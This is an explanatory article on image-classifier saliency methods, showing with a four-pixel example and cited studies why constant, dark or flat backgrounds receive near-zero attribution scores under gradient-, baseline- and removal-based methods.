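# Constant image backgrounds and near-zero saliency scores

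## What do "saliency score", "constant background" and "use" mean?

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image counted in a neural network's output for that image. Engineers use these maps to check whether an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale", relies on the object or on something else in the picture. Constant backgrounds, such as the black margin around a handwritten digit or the even blue behind an aeroplane, often score near zero. According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a tutorial article, a score close to zero indicates that the feature "did not influence" the output. On that reading, the network ignores these backgrounds. Whether that is right depends on what "constant" and "influence" mean, and people use both words in several ways.

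An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one number per class. The class with the largest number is the prediction. These numbers are called class scores, or logits. Most classifiers then apply a softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) produced some of the earliest saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They used the logits rather than the probabilities because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall.

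The maps of Simonyan and colleagues are made from the gradient, which is the list of the class score's slopes, one per pixel. Each slope measures how fast the score changes when that pixel brightens slightly and the others stay the same. They took the size of each slope, ignoring its sign, and arranged these numbers in the shape of the image. For a colour image, they used the largest size among each pixel's colour channels. To motivate the idea, they started from a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and wrote that the size of a pixel's weight "defines the importance" of that pixel for the class. The four-pixel example below shows where this claim is disputable, even for a linear score.

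A saliency score, or attribution, is the number a method gives one pixel for its part in one output of the network. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as the contribution of an input feature to a chosen output neuron, so the same pixel can count for "four" and against "nine". They also distinguish local from global attribution, using an example about money. Suppose capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are a local attribution, which describes the effect of small changes around the actual input. The second slope is larger, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If someone has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, however, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first.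 This split is a global attribution, which describes what each investment contributed compared with having put in nothing.

Slopes have another weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-variable network. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, even though an input of 0 would give an output of 0. To fix this, they compare the input with a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there". They argue that people assign blame in much the same way, by imagining the cause absent. For object recognition, they take the all-black image as the natural baseline because it contains no object and the network's score for it is near zero. They grant that an image of random noise also signals the absence of objects.

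An ordinary network has no input that means "missing". Ancona and colleagues point out that the baseline has to come from the same space as real images, so a pixel that is black in the image looks identical to a black placeholder for an absent pixel. Instead of a single baseline, some methods use a reference distribution, a set of inputs that they compare with the image one by one or on average. SHAP's *Front Page DeepExplainer MNIST Example*, a demonstration included with a popular attribution library, uses 100 randomly chosen training images.

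### Constant across images, within an image, or relative to the baseline

The familiar test case is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and then shifted it so that its centre of mass lies at the centre of the image. A pixel value of 0 means background and 255 means full stroke. (Their page calls the background white, but most software displays it as black.)

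This procedure leaves an outer zone that the pen strokes never reach. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (2024) note in *MNIST Dataset* that the peripheral pixels do not vary at all. Because this causes problems for one statistical model, they prescribe adding a little random noise to every image. In *Warning message while training the Model*, a forum thread about software that warns about such pixels, Cook (2018) gives the four corners as the usual example, since they are zero in all 42,000 images of the file. A pixel that has the same value in every image of a dataset is called a dataset-constant pixel, and it can't be identified from a single image.

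A flat region is an area of uniform colour within a single image, and its colour may differ in other images. A blue sky in a photograph is flat but not dataset-constant, because other photographs have a tree, a wing or a grey cloud in the same place. Flatness is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so a single pixel can lie in a flat region but cannot itself be flat.

A baseline-valued pixel is one whose value equals the baseline's value at that position. Whether a pixel is baseline-valued therefore depends on both the image and the baseline chosen by whoever runs the method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera with a black baseline. The camera's pixels are baseline-valued, even though the camera is the object in the picture and those positions are not constant across photographs. With a blue baseline that matches the sky, the sky's pixels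 would be baseline-valued instead.

An MNIST corner pixel can be constant in all of these senses at once, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. The SHAP example divides pixel values by 255, so the background stays at 0. With a baseline of zeros, the corner is dataset-constant, part of a flat region and baseline-valued. Ancona and colleagues also used a baseline of zeros, but they rescaled the digits so that the background is −1 and the stroke is 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. Their corner pixel is still dataset-constant and part of a flat region, but it differs from the baseline by 1. Two people who both report "MNIST with a zero baseline" may therefore have run quite different comparisons if they scaled the pixels differently.

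If the reference distribution is drawn from the dataset, the scaling doesn't matter for the corner. A pixel that is constant across the dataset has the same value in every reference image as in the image under study, whatever the scale. The blue sky doesn't match its reference, because the reference photographs have other things in its place.

### What counts as using a region

In the broadest sense of "use", a function uses a variable if it depends on it mathematically, meaning that some change to that variable, with the others held fixed, changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues base an axiom on this, Sensitivity(b), which requires a score of zero for any variable the function does not depend on. The interpretation in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* needs the converse, that a variable with a zero score has no influence, and Sensitivity(b) does not support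 that.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses a similar axiom called Dummy. A feature must get zero if, for any two values it might take and every setting of the other features, the output stays the same. Those values include ones the feature never has in any real example, which are the values in dispute for constant backgrounds. It therefore helps to distinguish two kinds of dependence.

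Dependence within the data means that the output changes when a region is given other values that occur there in the dataset. For example, a classifier's score for "airliner" might drop when the patch of sky behind the plane is replaced with the patch of forest from the same position in another photograph. Dependence outside the data means that the output changes only for values that never occur in that region. A digit classifier's output might change strongly if a bright dot were added to the corner of the image, but that corner is dark in every MNIST image, so the change never occurs on the dataset's images.

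It is unclear whether the second kind counts as "use". The network's response to the dot is a fact about the function, and it would matter to anyone who feeds the network a scan with a speck of dirt on it. But Sundararajan and colleagues warn that scores can fall on altered images because the training data contained nothing like them. The response may then be an accident of how the network extrapolates, with no role in how it tells digits apart. Both descriptions can be true of the same pixel, so the word "use" alone is not precise enough.

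The boundary between the two kinds of dependence is less clear than the definitions suggest. If we paste the sky from one photograph behind the submarine in another, the background region holds values that occur there in the dataset, but the whole image resembles nothing in the dataset. A change in the output still counts as dependence within the data, because the definition above applies to the region, not to the whole image.

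Chen and colleagues address this problem of composites for the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that splits an output among the features by averaging what each one contributes over every order in which they could be added. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features when it fills in the unknown ones, so it evaluates the model on what its critics call "impossible data points". The observational version preserves the correlations, but it can credit features that are not inputs to the model. Using a health survey of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The observational version gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with features that were.

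They call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data", and argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs an account of the bank's model. A biologist looking for genes behind a drug response wants to learn about the world, and uses the model only as a tool. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. The choice matters for constant backgrounds, but it is not the same as the distinction between dependence within the data and dependence outside it. The body mass index in the survey received credit even though the model had neither kind of dependence on it.

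Necessity is a stricter idea. A region is necessary if removing it changes the network's prediction. Suppose a network answers "ship" whenever it detects a hull or open water, and its score for "ship" is higher when it detects both. It still answers "ship" if only one of them is removed, so neither region is necessary, even though the score depends on each. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a method by Fong and Vedaldi that searches for the smallest deletion that changes the prediction, which is a search for something close to necessity. As with the baseline, deleting a region requires choosing what to replace it with, and a region may be necessary when it is replaced with grey but not when it is replaced with a blur.

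### An image with four pixels

For a real network nobody has a list of the correct saliency scores. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter on these methods, names this lack of a ground truth as the big problem with all of them. A function small enough to write out in full avoids it. Take an image with four pixels, each either dark (0) or bright (1), and let the class score for "four" be

f(x) = 1 + x1 + x2 − 2·x3 + 3·x4.

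Pixels x1 and x2 lie on strokes that both digits share. Pixel x3 is in the gap at the top, which is dark in an open 4 and bright in a 9, where a stroke closes the loop. Pixel x4 is in a corner and is always dark. Half of the images are fours, (1,1,0,0), and half are nines, (1,1,1,0). A four scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and a nine scores 3 − 2 = 1.

*Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* (2021) quotes the SHAP library's own account of the gap in an MNIST map, where the missing connection at the top makes the digit a four and not a nine. The evidence in Intel's *Explaining Custom CNN MNIST Classification Using the Attributions Explainer* is consistent with this. Its examples of the network's errors are fours mistaken for nines, and in some of them the writer had closed the top, which raised the score for "nine".

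| Pixel | Part of the image | Value in a four | Value in a nine | Weight | Same in every image? | Equal to a black baseline in a four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | stroke | 1 | 1 | +1 | yes | no |
| x2 | stroke | 1 | 1 | +1 | yes | no |
| x3 | gap at the top | 0 | 1 | −2 | no | yes |
| x4 | corner | 0 | 0 | +3 | yes | yes |

The strokes are also dataset-constant, which is easy to miss because nobody would call them background. In a four, x3 and x4 make up the dark part of the image and are the same colour, but only the corner is dark in every image.

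The score depends on x3 within the data, because brightening x3 turns a four into a nine, which is also in the dataset, and lowers f from 3 to 1. Brightening the corner pixel, x4, of a four raises f from 3 to 6, but the resulting image, (1,1,0,1), is not in the dataset, so the score depends on x4 only outside the data. Since x4 is 0 in every image in the dataset, any other weight on it would have fitted the fours and nines equally well.

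Simonyan and colleagues rank pixels in a linear score by the size of their weights. By that measure, the corner is the most important pixel in the image and the gap is second. Common methods that compare the image with a black baseline give both pixels a saliency score of exactly zero on a four. Yet the gap is the only pixel that separates fours from nines in this dataset, and the corner could double the linear score, although it is dark in every image.

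## Why do methods that multiply by the pixel value give a dark background zero?

The zeros for the gap and the corner of the four-pixel image come from a multiplication. Several popular methods compute a slope for each pixel and then multiply it by the pixel's value, or by the difference between that value and the baseline value. If the value or difference they multiply by is zero, the score is zero however steep the slope is.

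### Gradient × input and integrated gradients

Gradient × input is the simplest of these methods. For pixel i of an image x and a class score f, it gives

score_i = x_i × ∂f(x)/∂x_i,

where ∂f(x)/∂x_i is the slope of the class score at that pixel. According to Ancona and colleagues, its inventors wanted sharper maps than the plain gradient produces. It remains unclear how much of the extra sharpness comes from the image itself, because the multiplication copies the image's light and dark areas onto the map.

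Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses a baseline x' and an average slope:

score_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα.

The network receives the baseline at α = 0, the image at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. With a black baseline, each blend is a darkened copy of the image. The integral is the average slope at pixel i over all these blends. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of it.

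The averaging accounts for changes in the output that happen before it flattens out. For the one-variable network that levels off at an input of 1, gradient × input gives 0 at an input of 2. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input difference of 2 gives 1, the amount the output rose. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness.

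When a pixel equals its baseline value, x_i − x'_i is zero, so the product is zero whatever the value of the integral. This holds for any network with finite slopes, and using more steps doesn't change it. A completeness check can't reveal the problem either, because the other pixels' scores already add up to the full difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline.

A curved path from the baseline to the image doesn't help either. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a family of methods that use different paths, along which no pixel's value reverses direction. A pixel that starts and ends at the same value therefore stays constant, and its score is zero.

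Changing the baseline can move all the credit from one pixel to another, even when the network and the image stay the same. For example, let f be the nonlinear function s × (1 − g), where s is the brightness of a stroke pixel and g is the brightness of the gap pixel beside it. The score is 1 when the stroke is bright (s = 1) and the gap is dark (g = 0). For that image, integrated gradients gives the stroke 1 and the gap 0 with a black baseline, but gives the stroke 0 and the gap 1 with a white baseline. Both results satisfy completeness because f is 0 for both the all-black and all-white images.

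Few pixels in real photographs are exactly black, but nearly black ones are affected too. A pixel with a value of 5 out of 255 needs an average slope 51 times as steep as a white pixel's to reach the same score. In a colour image, the factor applies to each channel separately, so a pure red pixel compared with black can get a nonzero score only in its red channel.

### The hidden baseline of LRP and the open one of DeepLIFT

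Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has no baseline in its formula. It distributes the output for the chosen class backwards through the network, layer by layer. In the common version, ε-LRP, each neuron's share is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the neuron's sum. An input's contribution is its value times the connection weight. A pixel with a value of 0 contributes nothing to any neuron in the first layer, so it receives nothing.

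Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input if the network's only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They interpret both methods as implicitly using a baseline of zeros. They justify this baseline by noting that an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero for every class if the network has no additive constants and its nonlinearities pass through the origin. They found that the output is often near zero in ordinary networks also, which makes the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary".

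DeepLIFT compares the image with a baseline chosen by the user, called the reference. It runs the network once on each and records how much each neuron's activation differs. It then traces the difference in the output back to the differences in the pixels. Ancona and colleagues rewrote the method's main rule as (x_i − x'_i) times a modified slope, which replaces each nonlinearity's ordinary slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. A pixel that matches the reference therefore gets zero too, and users often choose a reference of zeros.

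On the four-pixel image these methods all agree, because its class score is linear. The gradient of f(x) = 1 + x1 + x2 − 2·x3 + 3·x4 is (1, 1, −2, 3) for every image. The four is (1, 1, 0, 0), so with a black baseline the scores are

(1×1, 1×1, 0×(−2), 0×3) = (1, 1, 0, 0).

The scores add up to 2, which satisfies completeness because the four has a class score of 3 and the all-black image has 1. With a white baseline, the differences from the baseline are (0, 0, −1, −1) and the scores are (0, 0, 2, −3). These add up to −1, which also satisfies completeness because the all-white image has a class score of 4.

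With a white baseline, the gap gets a positive score because a dark gap makes the class score for "four" 2 points higher than a white one would. The dark corner gets a negative score because a white corner would have added 3 points. The strokes now get zero, even though a digit classifier relies on them.

### Black objects on the map

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the same effect on photographs, using Inception V4, a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With a black baseline, the map for "killer whale" leaves out the black parts of the whale. In an interactive figure, readers can pick another baseline colour from the image, and areas of that colour then go dark on the map, even when they belong to the main object. According to the article, integrated gradients is "blind" to the baseline colour, and any single-colour baseline has this problem.

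The article also gives a medical example. A network estimates a patient's risk from several measurements, including blood sugar, and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar a score of zero, even though it is the reason for the high risk estimate.

Sundararajan and colleagues would say that a baseline is supposed to give zero to pixels that match it. They ask for a baseline with a near-zero class score, but they don't consider that enough. Someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, the resulting maps would reflect the microscope. The baseline should therefore contain no signal, so that whatever appears on the map comes from the image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution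 Baselines* accepts this part of the argument, since a map shouldn't highlight missing features.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend black as the reference image by analogy with everyday speech. People give a car's speed relative to the stationary road without saying so, and Cui and Fan argue that people likewise describe an image relative to a black one. But they also report that DETR, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, still outputs boxes and class scores when the input is entirely black. They conclude that those outputs should serve as the reference for the network's outputs on real images.

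The defence works well for the margin of an MNIST digit, where black stands for blank paper, but badly for the whale, whose black skin is part of the animal. The formula treats both the same way because their pixel values are the same. A near-zero class score for the black image does not guarantee that dark pixels are irrelevant. The function s × (1 − g) has a score of exactly zero on black, yet its dark gap gets no credit for a result that depends on it. Completeness concerns only the difference from the black image's score, so if a dark background already raises or lowers that score, the map does not show this effect at any pixel.

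### Changing the numbers without changing the image

Black gets zero in gradient × input only because people usually store black as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested other pixel values in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, using pixel values from 0 to 1, and it classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. They built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0.

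Kindermans and colleagues made the second network without training it, by copying the first network's weights and adjusting only the additive constants in the first layer. If a neuron computes w·x + b and every input shifts by m, a new constant of b − w·m cancels the shift exactly. The two networks therefore have the same outputs and slopes for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should produce the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

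The plain gradient passed the test, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, two methods for finding the input patterns that activate a network's neurons. None of these multiplies by the pixel value. Gradient × input and LRP failed, producing different maps for the two networks. Integrated gradients also failed with a baseline of zeros, because zero meant black for the first network and white for the second. It passed when the baseline was the smallest pixel value in the dataset, which is black in both versions.

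In the four-pixel example, let z = x − 1. The equivalent function is 4 + z1 + z2 − 2·z3 + 3·z4, and the input becomes (0, 0, −1, −1). The class score is still 3 and the gradient is still (1, 1, −2, 3), but gradient × input now gives (0, 0, 2, −3), the same scores that the white baseline gave. Changing only how the pixels are encoded has moved the nonzero scores from the strokes to the background.

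A shift that differs from pixel to pixel can do more damage. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and again adjusted the constants to compensate. Integrated gradients now failed with both of its baselines, because a uniform baseline no longer matches a black image with a checkerboard added. They also drew a cat and calculated the shift that would make the map of one digit resemble the cat. For gradient × input, they divided the desired scores by the slopes and subtracted the original pixel values. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, but the cat still appeared on the maps of gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients.

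The same method works on four pixels. If we add (−1, −1, 0, 1) to every image and compensate in the constant, the function becomes z1 + z2 − 2·z3 + 3·z4. The image of the four becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), and its class score is still 3. Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 0, 3), which again satisfies completeness but makes the corner, which is dark in every image, appear to explain the whole result.

For integrated gradients, the experiment partly tests the user's choice of baseline. If the user shifts the baseline together with the images, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the maps. Gradient × input and LRP have no baseline for the user to shift.

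PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP, passed all of these tests. It replaces the pixel's value with a number calculated from how the pixel varies together with the neuron's output across the dataset, and adding a constant doesn't change that number. For a linear function, a pixel that never varies across the dataset gets zero. In the four-pixel example only the gap varies, so it gets all the credit. The corner and the strokes get zero because they are constant, regardless of their colour.

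Ordinary image preparation also shifts the pixel values, because many programs subtract the dataset's average pixel value and then divide by the standard deviation. For MNIST, the usual values are 0.1307 and 0.3081, so black becomes about −0.42 and a full stroke becomes about 2.82. Zero now stands for a dark grey, about 33 on the scale from 0 to 255. With this encoding, gradient × input gives the four-pixel image scores of about (0.87, 0.87, 0.26, −0.39). The dark pixels' scores are small but no longer zero.

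In the MNIST networks of Ancona and colleagues, the background is −1 and the baseline of zeros is mid-grey. For a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the dark space in the middle of the digit. This seems plausible, since an empty middle is a good clue for a zero, and they tested it by setting pixels to mid-grey one at a time, in order of their scores. They ran the same test with a method that scores each pixel by removing it alone, which had not highlighted the dark space. That method's ranking lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking lowered it more. They argue that changing one pixel in the middle matters little while its neighbours are still dark, but changing many of them together matters a lot more. With a black baseline of −1, the same formula would have given all of those dark pixels exactly zero.

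### Other baselines and their costs

Black remains a common choice of reference. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use it for every path-based method they compare and call it standard practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every method of this kind needs a reference, whether or not its users state one, and that studies should report it. For a dark background, studies would also have to state how the pixels were encoded.

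Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) use two baselines in *XRAI*, one black and one white. In their example of a black beetle on a bright background, integrated gradients with only the black baseline highlights the background and leaves out the middle of the beetle. With both baselines, dark and bright pixels receive scores. The researchers note that a pixel's distances from black and white add to 1, so every pixel has the same total weight.

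That guarantee holds only for absolute distances. A pixel's difference from black is positive and its difference from white is negative, so adding the maps can cancel them out. For a linear function, averaging the scores over several baselines gives the same result as using the average baseline. Black and white average to mid-grey, so a mid-grey pixel gets zero. A real network is not linear, so the cancellation will rarely be exact, but averaging can move the near-zero scores to another shade.

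The table compares several baselines on the four-pixel image, whose class score is 3.

| Baseline | Stroke x1 | Stroke x2 | Gap x3 | Corner x4 | Sum of scores | Class score of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Dark grey (0.13) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.26 | −0.39 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Mid-grey, or the average of black and white | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
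| White | 0 | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 4 |
| Farthest image, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

Every baseline that gives the gap a score also gives the corner a larger one. The formula does not distinguish dependence within the data, as on the gap, from dependence outside it, as on the corner. Switching the baseline from black to white to recover the gap's score therefore also gives the corner, which has never varied, a large negative score.

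The last row uses what *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls the maximum distance baseline. Each baseline pixel takes whichever extreme value is farther from the corresponding image pixel. The two never match, so no score is zero merely because of the pixel's colour. However, this baseline is close to a negative of the image, so it contains a lot of information about the image and is a poor stand-in for "nothing there".

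The baseline can also be random noise. A single noisy baseline can match the image at some pixels by chance and give those pixels zero, so the article averages over many, which takes more computation than a constant baseline. Kapishnikov and colleagues add that the maps change from one run to the next, and that random differences can produce patterns unrelated to the image.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, compared noise with a black baseline on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with random values, one after another, and measured how quickly the class score fell. A lower number means a faster fall. For one network, DenseNet121, black scored 23.63, a single noisy baseline 21.51 and five noisy baselines 21.54. Noise helped modestly,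 and extra baselines added nothing on this measure. The test may also favour noisy baselines, because it replaces patches with the same kind of noise. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises a similar question about its own tests, in which a blurred baseline did especially well when pixels were removed by blurring.

Goh and colleagues object to both baselines for another reason. Black images and noise images are usually very unlike the photographs that a network learned from. They suspect that no single baseline can suit every image and also stay close to the dataset. Their alternative, SmoothTaylor, compares the image with slightly noisy copies of itself. It multiplies the slope at each copy by the difference between the image and the copy, then averages the products. The difference is the added noise, so the method treats black pixels like any others. But for a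 linear function the positive and negative noise cancels, and with enough copies every pixel's score approaches zero. The method therefore gives no useful information about the four-pixel image. Averaging over real training photographs avoids unfamiliar baselines, but it still gives zero to pixels that have the same value throughout the dataset.

Myana and colleagues keep the black baseline and drop the factor (x_i − x'_i). They wanted to stop maps from changing drastically after imperceptible changes to an image, and the effect on black pixels is a by-product. At each step from the baseline to the image, their method divides the change in the class score among all pixels in proportion to exp(slope²/τ), where the setting τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. They found that τ = 3 works for several networks.

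On the four-pixel image, that setting gives scores of about (0.10, 0.10, 0.28, 1.51). The class score rises by 2 from the black image to this one, and three quarters of that rise goes to the corner pixel, which stays black throughout. A pixel that the network ignores would also get a positive score, because its slope is zero and exp(0) is 1. This violates Sensitivity(b), the axiom that such a pixel must get zero. With thousands of pixels, each such pixel's share would usually be tiny, but a positive score would no longer show that the class score depends on the pixel.

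Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline avoids singling out a colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* takes the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who used blurring to delete parts of an image. A whale's black skin, which matches a black baseline, differs from the blurred one where it meets something brighter, because the blur mixes the two. According to the article, this baseline favours fine detail, since each of its pixels is a weighted average of a pixel and its neighbours, and a pixel that resembles its neighbours may get a low score. In the middle of a flat region, all the pixels within reach of the blur have the same value, so the average equals the original and the score is exactly zero. An even blue sky therefore scores zero, although it would get a nonzero score with a black baseline if the slopes there were not zero.

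## Why does deleting, blurring or resampling a flat region often change nothing?

Removal methods replace part of an image, run the network on the edited image, and score the part by how far the class score falls. The simplest of them, occlusion, moves a black or grey patch across the image and records the fall at each position. Removal methods don't use slopes or multiply by pixel values, but occlusion still often gives a dark background a near-zero score, as gradient × input does, because painting black over black leaves the image unchanged.

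### Replacing a region with itself

Let x be the image and x* the copy in which the method has replaced region R. The score of R is f(x) − f(x*).

If the replacement equals the original values in R, then x* = x.

Therefore f(x) − f(x*) = f(x) − f(x) = 0, for every function f.

The proof holds for any network, so a score of zero can't distinguish a network that ignores R from one whose output depends entirely on R. A nearly equal replacement is not much more informative, because the class score can change by at most the steepest slope between x and x* times the distance between them. Shifting a sky by one grey level will therefore usually produce a tiny score, whatever the sky contributes.

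Each kind of replacement has its own blind spot:

| Replacement | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|
| One fixed colour | Regions of that colour |
| A blurred copy of the image | The middle of a flat region |
| The region's own average colour | Any flat region |
| The region's own pixels, shuffled | Any flat region |
| Content generated from the surroundings | Regions that the surroundings predict well |
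| The same region in other images of the dataset | Dataset-constant pixels |

Trying several replacements is sensible, but they may not be independent checks. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compares eleven replacements on photographs, including painting with zeros, painting with the dataset's median colour, and shuffling pixels within a small area. On the margin of an MNIST digit stored with black as 0, these three all return the original image. (The median is black because most MNIST pixels are background.) Zero scores from all three are therefore no better evidence than a zero score from one.

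LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) switches off random sets of image patches, runs the network on each resulting image, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches were on. A patch's weight in the linear model is its saliency score. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), LIME usually switches a patch off by painting it in a baseline colour. If the user instead fills each patch with its own average colour, a patch of even sky stays the same, while a patch of feathers becomes a smooth blob. The sky's weight will then be near zero and the feathers may get a large one, even if the network relies on both equally.

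### Other images as the replacement

Resampling avoids the choice of a colour. It fills the removed pixels with whatever other images in the dataset have in the same places, and averages over many such images. Shapley values can use this kind of replacement. For any set S of pixels, Sarpong and Commey write the interventional version as

v(S) = the average, over reference images x', of f(x_S, x'_rest).

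The mixed image keeps the studied image's values for the pixels in S and takes all other pixels from x'. A pixel's Shapley value is a weighted average, over all possible sets S, of how much v rises when that pixel is added to S. If the pixel has the same value in every reference image as in the studied image, adding it to S leaves the mixed image unchanged. v then never rises, so the pixel's Shapley value is zero.

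The observational version gives the same zero for a different reason. It averages f only over images that agree with the studied image on S. If every image has a dark corner, also requiring a dark corner excludes no images, so the average stays the same.

Expected gradients applies the same idea to integrated gradients. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the formula as

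score_i = the average of (x_i − x'_i) × ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i,

where each term uses a random training image x' and a random α between 0 and 1.

For the four in the four-pixel example, the slopes are (1, 1, −2, 3). Half of the reference images are fours and half are nines.

| Reference image | Difference from the four | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four, (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
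| Nine, (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| Average | | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

The scores sum to 1, which is the four's class score (3) minus the average class score of the reference images (2). Interventional Shapley values are the same here, because for a linear function both methods multiply a pixel's weight by the difference between its value and its average value. This gives −2 × (0 − 0.5) = 1 for the gap and 3 × (0 − 0) = 0 for the corner.

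The gap now gets a nonzero score, unlike with a black baseline, and the corner no longer gets the large negative score it had with a white baseline. This is the best answer so far to the question of which pixels set this image apart from the others in the dataset. The strokes and the corner get zero because they never vary, as with PatternAttribution. The scores would still be (0, 0, 1, 0) if the corner's weight were 300 or 0, because they correctly describe dependence within the data but contain no information about dependence outside it.

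A pixel can score zero even if it isn't constant across the whole dataset. If a pen stroke crosses a pixel in one image out of 1,000, there is about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) that none of the SHAP example's 100 randomly chosen reference images has a stroke there. The pixel then scores exactly zero in every image where it is dark, though a different random sample might have given it a nonzero score.

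A corner does get a score when its brightness varies between images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a version of decoy MNIST in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images classified more than 99% of them correctly, and the expected gradients maps highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. In an image of a 0, the corner is as black as in ordinary MNIST, so covering it with a black patch changes nothing, but comparing it with the brighter corners of other digits can give it a score.

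A blue sky can get a nonzero saliency score from resampling too, but the drop in the class score might come from the edges of the pasted-in region rather than the loss of the sky.

### The husky and the snow

Inpainting avoids the visible seams by using a generative model to fill the hole with something plausible, based on the rest of the image. But the most plausible filling may be what was there before. Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of a dog's snout, which a generative model may draw again.

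Picard and colleagues describe a worse case, based on the example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow. They consider Deletion, a test of saliency maps that replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how quickly the class score falls. Suppose a network recognises a husky only by the snow behind it. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it first, but the inpainting model puts snow back. The class score hardly moves, so the correct map fails the test. If a map wrongly ranks the dog first, the inpainting model replaces the dog with more snow, which adds evidence for "husky".

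The husky is a thought experiment, but the same article shows an actual failure of inpainting. One saliency map selected scattered pixels and another selected a more structured pattern. The inpainting model filled both sets of holes and produced nearly the same picture, so the test could not distinguish between the two maps.

Even backgrounds are among the easiest things to inpaint. When snow, sky or a studio backdrop surrounds the hole, a good model fills it with more of the same. Better inpainting therefore brings the background's saliency score closer to zero without making the score more informative.

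Replacements that don't restore the background have the opposite problem. Picard and colleagues tested eleven replacements on ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They measured how much information each replacement removed by tracking how far the network's logits fell as the replacement spread over the image. They measured how unfamiliar the edited image had become by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also moved the images farther from the training data, and none did well on both measures.

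They also gave the network images made up only of the replacement. The network still confidently predicted some class for most of the replacements they tried. It processes a grey rectangle as ordinary image content, even though people see the rectangle as covering something.

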